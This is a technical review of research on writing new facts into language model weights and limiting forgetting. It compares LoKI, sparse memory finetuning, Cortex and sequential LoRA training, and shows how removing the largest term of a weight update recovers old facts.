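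Other results show how much the training procedure can matter. Yang and colleagues compared two ways of teaching facts: training on each fact until the model learned it, then moving to the next, and going through the whole set repeatedly. With the adapter method AdaLoRA and the same layers trained, going through the whole set repeatedly raised success on 1,000 facts in LLaMA-3-8B from 3.8% to 90.5%. In Ramnauth and Scassellati's experiments, Gemma learned 51.2% of the causal relationships with 10 examples each and 92.7% with 24. Neither result compares layers at different depths, so the evidence that the early quarter learns slowly is indirect. Giving each quarter more examples and its own learning rate would test whether it does.

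The answers may also have been unusually hard for early layers. "Lumo" is an invented name, so the model has to learn to produce it as well as to associate it with Norvessa. An early adapter can change the output only through later layers, which have never learned to write "Lumo" in reply to such a question. A late adapter can push the output towards the name more directly. For "daxel", the answer is an ordinary word, and early layers need only make the new word resemble "bird", which the rest of the model can already process. Back and colleagues found an advantage for early layers on CounterFact, which also uses familiar answers.

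This would explain both the contrast between facts and words and the disagreement with Back's result, but nobody has tested it directly. Feng's results count somewhat against it, because OLMo learned to rank new people's names correctly as answers with its last eight layers frozen. A simple test would be to teach Llama that Norvessa's capital is Lisbon instead of Lumo, with everything else unchanged. If the early quarter then did as well as the late layers, the difficulty would be in producing an unfamiliar answer, and the late layers' advantage would be weak evidence of where facts are stored.

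### Later training and the edited layer

Edits can work at many depths, but whether they survive further training depends partly on which layers are trained. *Retention analysis of edited knowledge after fine-tuning* (2025) tested this by editing layer 10 of GPT-2 XL, using ROME or ordinary fine-tuning, and then fine-tuning different groups of layers on new material. Training the layers around layer 10 erased the most edited facts. Training only the layers after 40 preserved the edited facts as well as the model's original knowledge.

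## Writing new facts into weights that old knowledge uses little

Ge and colleagues found the complements of their GPT-2 circuits easier to edit than the circuits, and suggested that developers edit the complement to protect what a model already does. Two later methods take a similar approach. LoKI trains weights that contribute little to existing knowledge, while sparse memory finetuning trains weights that the model uses heavily for the new fact but rarely for other text. Both reduced forgetting in tests. But much forgetting may happen because a model loses access to facts it still stores, and leaving the weights that store them unchanged may not prevent that.

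### How LoKI chooses weights

*LoKI* (Wang, Ping and colleagues, 2026) trains part of each layer's second feed-forward matrix. It divides this matrix into groups of weights, one group for each coordinate of the residual stream. In Qwen2.5-0.5B, each layer has 896 groups, and each group contains one weight from each of the layer's 4,864 neurons.

The LoKI paper calls its groups "knowledge vectors" and cites the work on key-value memories, but a group differs from the value vectors that Geva and colleagues studied, which each belong to a single neuron. Training a LoKI group changes what every neuron in the layer writes, but only in one coordinate.

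The researchers score the groups with MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, and a variant of the attribution formula for knowledge neurons. The variant averages the gradient of the target answer's score as one coordinate of the layer's output rises from zero to its actual value. Unlike the original formula, it does not multiply this average by the actual value.

For each question, the method marks the lowest-scoring groups in every layer, for example the lowest 10%. It then trains the groups marked most often, taking the same number from each layer. The choice doesn't depend on the new task, so each model needs scoring only once.

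The published formulas contain no absolute value, so a "low contribution" may be a strongly negative one. If three groups score 5, 0.1 and −4, LoKI marks the third, even though changing it affects the answer far more than changing the second. A layer with large gradients would contain both extremes, which would also explain why high- and low-scoring groups cluster in the same layers, a result the researchers found surprising.

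A removal test partly supports the scores, but not for factual recall. In Llama-3.1-8B, setting the highest-scoring 1% of groups to zero lowered results on six benchmarks by 36.7% on average, compared with 11.4% for the lowest-scoring 1%. On TriviaQA, a test of factual recall, the model scored 65.8 before the removal, 62.3 without the highest-scoring groups and 62.1 without the lowest-scoring ones. The method therefore did not distinguish the weights that matter for recalling trivia. Because MMLU is multiple-choice, the scores may partly measure how the model picks an option.

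### New tasks and old abilities

Wang and colleagues taught Llama to call software functions and taught Qwen to rate how relevant a text is to a search query. These are skills, so the experiments do not test how well LoKI teaches new facts. DoRA, PiSSA and CorDA in the table are variants of LoRA. The ranking column compares the quality of Qwen's top search result with the quality under full fine-tuning, and the loss columns show averages over six benchmarks.

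| Method | Llama: function calls | Llama: average loss | Llama: TriviaQA | Qwen: ranking | Qwen: average loss | Qwen: TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | – | 65.8 | −78.7% | – | 24.4 |
| Full fine-tuning | – | – | – | 0 | 84.1% | 4.7 |
| LoRA | 58.3% | 16.1% | 64.6 | – | – | – |
| DoRA | 58.9% | 4.9% | 64.0 | −11.2% | 12.2% | 19.3 |
| PiSSA | 54.0% | 48.9% | 52.5 | −9.7% | 49.0% | 11.3 |
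| CorDA | – | – | – | −2.6% | 84.2% | 4.6 |
| LoKI, 10% of groups | 56.8% | 0.3% | 65.9 | −0.3% | 8.9% | 20.5 |
| LoKI, 30% of groups | 58.9% | 1.2% | 65.5 | +2.1% | 0.5% | 20.1 |

LoKI learned the new tasks about as well as the best alternatives and had the smallest average losses, but its advantage in factual recall was much smaller. In Qwen, its average loss of 0.5% combines a 17.5% fall on TriviaQA with a 24% rise on HellaSwag, a multiple-choice test of how a passage continues. DoRA fell 20.8% on TriviaQA. In Llama, even ordinary LoRA lost only about one point on TriviaQA, and most of its average loss came from two multiple-choice tests.

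Some of the losses are probably changes in how the model answers rather than lost knowledge. After full fine-tuning, Qwen scored zero on both multiple-choice tests, where guessing would give 25% and 50%. A model that had only forgotten the answers would still choose the right option sometimes. Qwen may have kept writing relevance ratings, which the benchmark would count as wrong.

When LoKI trained 30% of the groups in Qwen instead of 10%, it also used a learning rate 0.4 times as high. Wang and colleagues suggest that the lower rate is why training more weights led to less forgetting.

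### Training the high-scoring weights instead

The most direct test of LoKI's rule is to train weights with high scores. Wang and colleagues did this with Qwen, choosing either the highest- or the lowest-scoring 10% of groups across the whole model. Results on the ranking task come from a longer version of the paper, again relative to full fine-tuning:

| Groups trained | Ranking, top result | Ranking, top ten | TriviaQA | Average loss |
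|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoKI: low-scoring, same number per layer | −0.3% | −2.2% | 20.5 | 8.9% |
| Highest-scoring in the whole model | +0.4% | −1.2% | 11.0 | 39.0% |
| Lowest-scoring in the whole model | −2.6% | −3.0% | 9.8 | 30.5% |

Training the lowest-scoring groups damaged trivia recall slightly more than training the highest-scoring groups, which suggests that a low score does not mark a safe place to write new facts. The lowest-scoring groups' smaller average loss is due entirely to one benchmark, WinoGrande. Without it, the average loss is 36.1% for the lowest-scoring groups and 34.9% for the highest.

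The highest-scoring groups also learned the new task best. In GPT-2, by contrast, the weights that mattered for old knowledge had resisted edits. But those edits contradicted the model's existing knowledge, and learning to rank texts does not.

Spreading the trained weights evenly over the layers clearly helped, but choosing low-scoring groups may have contributed nothing, because Wang and colleagues did not test high-scoring or random groups with the same even spread. Training a random 10% of the groups in every layer would be an especially important control, since *CircuitKIT* found that freezing most of a model reduced forgetting whether the trained weights were selected deliberately or at random.

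### A memory with a million slots

Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues (2025), in *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning*, used a model in which each token uses only a tiny share of one layer's weights. They replaced the feed-forward layer in the middle of a 1.3-billion-parameter model with a memory layer, a table of one million slots, and pretrained the model that way. Each slot i has a key k_i and a value v_i. For a token's vector x, the layer computes a query q(x), finds the 32 keys that match it best and adds up their values:

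y = Σ s_i · v_i, where s = softmax(k_i · q(x)) over the 32 slots.

Another step then scales y depending on x. Four heads do this separately, so the model reads at most 128 slots per token, about 0.01% of the table. In an ordinary feed-forward layer, a typical input activates a far larger share of the neurons.

A new fact could go into any slots that its tokens read, but some of these slots also help with grammar or other general predictions. To avoid them, Lin and colleagues borrowed TF-IDF, a score that search engines use to find words characteristic of a document:

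score(i) = c(i) / C · ln((B + 1) / (b(i) + 1)).

Here c(i) is how often the training batch reads slot i, and C is the batch's total number of reads. B is the number of background batches, 1,000 batches of web text in the main experiments, and b(i) is how many of them read slot i at least once. Suppose a batch makes 10,000 reads in total:

| Slot | Reads in the batch | Background batches that read it | Score |
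|---|---|---|---|
| A | 200 | 1,000 | 0.02 · ln(1,001 / 1,001) = 0 |
| B | 50 | 9 | 0.005 · ln(1,001 / 10) = 0.0230 |
| C | 2 | 0 | 0.0002 · ln(1,001 / 1) = 0.0014 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Slot B scores highest. Ranking by reads alone would pick A, which all kinds of text use. Ranking only by how little other text uses a slot would tie C and D, but training could not store the fact in D, because the batch never reads that slot and its gradient is zero. Each training step updates the values of the top-scoring slots and leaves the keys and the rest of the model unchanged.

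LoKI can select weights without using the new task because the weights it selects take part in processing every input. Changing them can therefore affect the answer to any question, whereas changing slot B affects only tokens for which the model reads that slot and tokens that depend on them.

### How much sparse updates forget

Lin and colleagues turned 1,000 TriviaQA questions into statements and taught them to the model one at a time, with each batch containing paraphrases of a single fact. They measured forgetting by the drop in F1, a measure of word overlap with the right answer, on a different question set, Natural Questions. F1 fell by 89% after full fine-tuning, 71% after LoRA and 11% after sparse updates, which changed 500 slots per step. All three methods taught the new facts about equally well. The pattern was similar when the model learned from Wikipedia passages instead of single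 facts.

Part of the gap comes from the optimizers. Sparse updates used plain gradient descent, while the other methods used AdamW, which adapts the step size for each weight. With plain gradient descent, one LoRA setting raised F1 on the new facts from about 0.36 to 0.58 and lowered the Natural Questions score from 0.14 to 0.09, a loss of 36%. Sparse updates raised F1 on the new facts further, to above 0.7. They also caused less forgetting when every method used AdamW.

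Comparisons within the memory model are more informative, because the baselines above used an ordinary model with a different starting accuracy. Full fine-tuning of the memory model caused severe forgetting, so a memory layer alone does not prevent it. Training the 500 most-read slots taught the facts about as well as training slots chosen by TF-IDF, but caused more forgetting. With only 50 slots, choosing by TF-IDF improved both learning and retention.

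When Lin and colleagues took the background reads from the TriviaQA questions instead of web text, the model learned the facts slightly less well and forgot significantly more. This is evidence that avoiding slots used by old knowledge helps, which the LoKI experiments could not show.

They also counted the slots that every paraphrase of a fact shared with the corresponding question, and typically found 100 to 500. But in two of their three printed examples, training 25 slots was enough to produce the right answer, and the third took 100. Twenty-five slots hold 25,600 weights, close to the 28,000 that Chang and colleagues used to plant a sentence in GPT-2 small.

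### Adding memory to ordinary models

Most models do not have memory layers, so *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning* (Goyal, Kanchi and colleagues, 2026) added them to an already trained Qwen2.5-0.5B. The researchers replaced three feed-forward layers with memory layers and trained the new parts on conversations, a step they call healing, before teaching the model new facts. The model learned quickly with sparse updates. With full fine-tuning, it learned little in the same number of steps and got worse at mathematics. The size of the advantage is unclear because the results are reported as curves, without comparing the two methods at the same amount of learning.

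They also introduced another score for choosing slots, based on KL divergence:

score(i) = p(i) · ln(p(i) / p_background(i)),

where p(i) is the slot's share of reads in the batch and p_background(i) is its share in background text. A follow-up by the same four researchers, Gupta, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Memory Finetuning as a Low-Forgetting Alternative to LoRA and Full Finetuning*, calculated the background share from the number of reads. Suppose every background batch reads a certain slot, but the slot receives only 0.01% of background reads. If it receives 2% of the reads in the new batch, its KL score is 0.02 · ln(200) = 0.106, and its TF-IDF score is zero. The KL rule can therefore select a slot that all text uses occasionally.

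The follow-up trained Qwen on 60,000 medical exam questions with four options each. Besides replacing feed-forward layers, the researchers tried keeping them and adding the memory's output, multiplied by a small number. They either fixed this number or trained it along with the slots.

| Method | Medical questions | Perplexity on Wikipedia text | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 34.4% | 13.1 | 25.6% |
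| Memory replaces layers, TF-IDF | 35.5% | 16.5 | 20.7% |
| Memory replaces layers, KL | 35.4% | 16.6 | 17.9% |
| Memory added, TF-IDF | 34.6% | 12.8 | 25.5% |
| Memory added, KL | 36.9% | 12.7 | 25.2% |
| Memory added, trained scale, TF-IDF | 36.9% | 13.5 | 24.5% |
| Memory added, trained scale, KL | 37.8% | 13.1 | 22.3% |
| LoRA | 39.0% | 15.5 | 19.3% |
| Full fine-tuning | 39.8% | 18.9 | 16.3% |

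Replacing feed-forward layers was the worst option, because the model learned little and forgot a lot. The discarded layers may have held some of the lost facts, but the experiment does not separate the effect of discarding the layers from the effect of the later training.

Models with added memory forgot little, but they also learned less. Except for the two versions that replaced layers, the methods that learned more also forgot more. A gain of 2.5 points on the medical questions came with a loss of about one point or less on TriviaQA, a gain of 3.4 with a loss of 3.3, and a gain of 5.4 with a loss of 9.3. If a LoRA run had been stopped at a gain of 2.5 points, it might have forgotten just as little, but Gupta and colleagues did not test this. Lin's group varied the learning rate and other settings for every method and found that sparse updates still had the best trade-off between learning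 and forgetting, so the evidence is stronger for models pretrained with memory layers.

Another approach is to store new facts in added weights, which hold no old knowledge. *Cortex* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) adds new neurons to the feed-forward layers and freezes all existing weights. It trains the new neurons to reproduce the model's own behaviour when the new information is in its prompt. After 50 factual edits in a row, a 14-billion-parameter model recovered 88.9% of the benefit of having the facts in the prompt and kept 99.8% of its original score on other questions. AlphaEdit, which changes existing weights, recovered 22.7% and kept 96.0%. Freezing the old weights cannot explain all of this retention, because the new neurons process every input and add to the same residual stream, so they could still override old answers. The training also included general questions paired with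 the model's original responses, which helps preserve those answers.

### Twenty facts, one after another

Continual learning is harder than a single edit, because each new fact goes into weights that earlier facts have changed. O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues taught Qwen3-4B twenty invented facts in sequence (*Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, 2026). One is that a metal called Zorvathine melts when cooled below −10 °C. They trained a LoRA adapter on each fact and merged it into the model before training on the next.

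The researchers compared two kinds of training data. One repeated the same statement in two formats. The other used 24 varied examples, including rewordings, questions and consequences of the fact. After training on the twentieth fact, the model correctly answered 1% of questions about the first nineteen with repeated statements and 46% with varied examples. On a second set of facts, the figures were 2.9% and 36.8%.

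A further experiment shows that the data for the *later* facts made the difference. The researchers taught one fact, followed by ten others, and tested the model on the first:

| First fact taught with | Ten later facts: repeated statements | Ten later facts: varied examples |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated statements | 9.0% | 47.8% |
| Varied examples | 7.8% | 44.2% |

How the model learned the first fact had almost no effect on whether it retained that fact. The same matrices were trainable throughout, so retention can change greatly even when the set of trainable weights stays the same. O'Neill and colleagues caution that repeated statements also produced larger weight changes, which may explain part of the difference.

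They then tried to keep the updates from interfering with each other by using O-LoRA, which penalizes a new adapter for responding to the same input directions as earlier ones. The penalty reduced the overlap from 0.0076 to 0.0029, on a scale where 1 means identical, but accuracy on earlier facts was only slightly higher with it (46.7%) than without it (44.4%). This is weak evidence against separating updates, because there was so little overlap to remove. Even without the penalty, the overlap was close to the roughly 0.006 (16/2,560) expected between two random sets of 16 directions in Qwen3-4B's 2,560-dimensional vectors. The penalty also protects only earlier adapters, not the model's original knowledge.

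Some facts still affected the model's predictions after it stopped using them to answer questions. O'Neill and colleagues looked at 54 cases in which the model failed every question about a fact it had learned from repeated statements. The log probability of a sentence stating the fact was still higher than before training, with a median of 69% of the original increase remaining. In 68.8% of the wrong answers, the model gave information from a later fact.

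Some of the remaining log probability may not be specific to the fact, because training on any invented statement could make similar statements more probable. Measuring the same increase for invented facts that the model never learned would show how much is general. Besides losing access to earlier facts, the model became less capable overall. Even with varied examples, its average score on a small set of mathematics, knowledge and formatting questions fell from 81.0% to 62.3% after training on twenty facts.

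Direct edits can also leave old facts in place. O'Neill and colleagues cite a 2026 study in which masking fewer than 10% of the edited weights reversed over 70% of the ROME and MEMIT edits tested.

### Removing one direction of the update

Palit and colleagues showed in small transformers that learning new facts can shift all the old ones in the same direction and hide them. They then tested whether reversing this shift could recover old facts in OLMo 2 1B, an ordinary pretrained model.

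Suppose a model scores its old answers to three questions 3, 2 and 4 points higher than the new ones. Training raises the scores of all three new answers by 5 points, plus a further 0.5, 2.5 and 0.2 points respectively, so all three old answers now lose. Removing the shared 5 points puts the first and third old answers back ahead by 2.5 and 3.8 points, but the second still trails by 0.5. The model had lost access to the first and third facts, and only the second needs relearning.

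In a real model, the common push is part of the weight changes. Singular value decomposition splits any change to a matrix into a sum of rank-one terms, ordered by size. If all the new facts push in the same direction, that push should dominate the largest term. Palit and colleagues removed the largest term from the change to each of the 112 matrices in OLMo's attention and feed-forward blocks. It accounted for about 15% of the squared size of a typical change. As a control, they removed a random rank-one term of the same size.

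The old facts were CounterFact statements, on which the model scored 87% before fine-tuning. The new facts either gave random answers to invented people or matched real products with their manufacturers:

| New facts | Training steps | Old facts: as trained | Old facts: largest term removed | Old facts: random term removed | New facts: as trained | New facts: largest term removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
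| Invented people | 80 | 28% | 77% | 28% | 3% | 1% |
| Invented people | 400 | 38% | 70% | 38% | 90% | 40% |
| Real products | 80 | 73% | 88% | 73% | 46% | 25% |
| Real products | 400 | 55% | 79% | 55% | 100% | 66% |

The old facts that returned must have survived in the weights, because the researchers added nothing to the model. The random control had no effect, so shrinking the update slightly is not enough to bring them back.

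The removal also erased many of the new facts, so it may only have returned the model to an earlier stage of training. For the real products, Palit and colleagues checked this by comparing the edited model with earlier stages that had learned the same share of new facts. When both knew 21% of the new facts, the edited model knew 88% of the old ones and the earlier stage knew 81%. At 34% of the new facts, the figures were 88% and 73%, and at 66% they were 79% and 72%. The edited model therefore had a better combination of old and new facts than ordinary training reached at any point, but the advantage was much smaller than it appears in the table.

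The model partly recovered the old facts during training when the new facts were about invented people, but it kept losing them when the new facts were about real products. Palit and colleagues think this is because a product's type gives a clue to its maker, as a car model points to a carmaker, so the common push keeps helping the model learn and training never undoes it. The two kinds of new facts also differ in other ways, so this explanation needs a more controlled test.

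### Sparing weights and sparing inputs

Training only weights that old knowledge uses little, as LoKI does, may not stop the training from shifting the model's outputs on new and old questions alike. If the new examples share a format, the trained weights can learn a response to that format and apply it to old questions too, even though the frozen weights still store the old facts.

TF-IDF may do better because it also restricts which inputs a change can affect. Changes to slots that the model reads for many kinds of questions are the most likely to shift many facts in the same direction, and TF-IDF rejects those slots if the model also reads them on the background text. This could be one reason for the low forgetting in Lin's results, but none of the studies of sparse memory measured whether old facts shifted in the same direction.

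Besides losing access to old facts, a model can lose accuracy as individual facts slowly drift. In a small artificial memory, Palit and colleagues blocked the common push throughout training. This prevented the early collapse, but old-fact accuracy still ended at 45%, compared with 51% without the block. By then, most of the loss came from the slower drift. Replaying 16 of the 128 old facts raised the lowest accuracy on the others from 17% to 50%, but raised their final accuracy only from 54% to 62%. Sparing weights that old facts depend on might reduce the slower loss, even if it does little for the early collapse.

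Palit's removal method could help separate the two effects in LoKI. An experimenter would train Qwen on the ranking task twice, updating only LoKI's chosen weights in one run and a random set of the same size from each layer in the other, then remove the largest term from each weight change. If TriviaQA scores recovered equally in both runs, most of the loss would have been lost access to stored facts, and LoKI's choice of weights would have done little to prevent it. If the model trained on the random set still scored lower after the removal, that would be evidence that LoKI's choice protects the stored facts.
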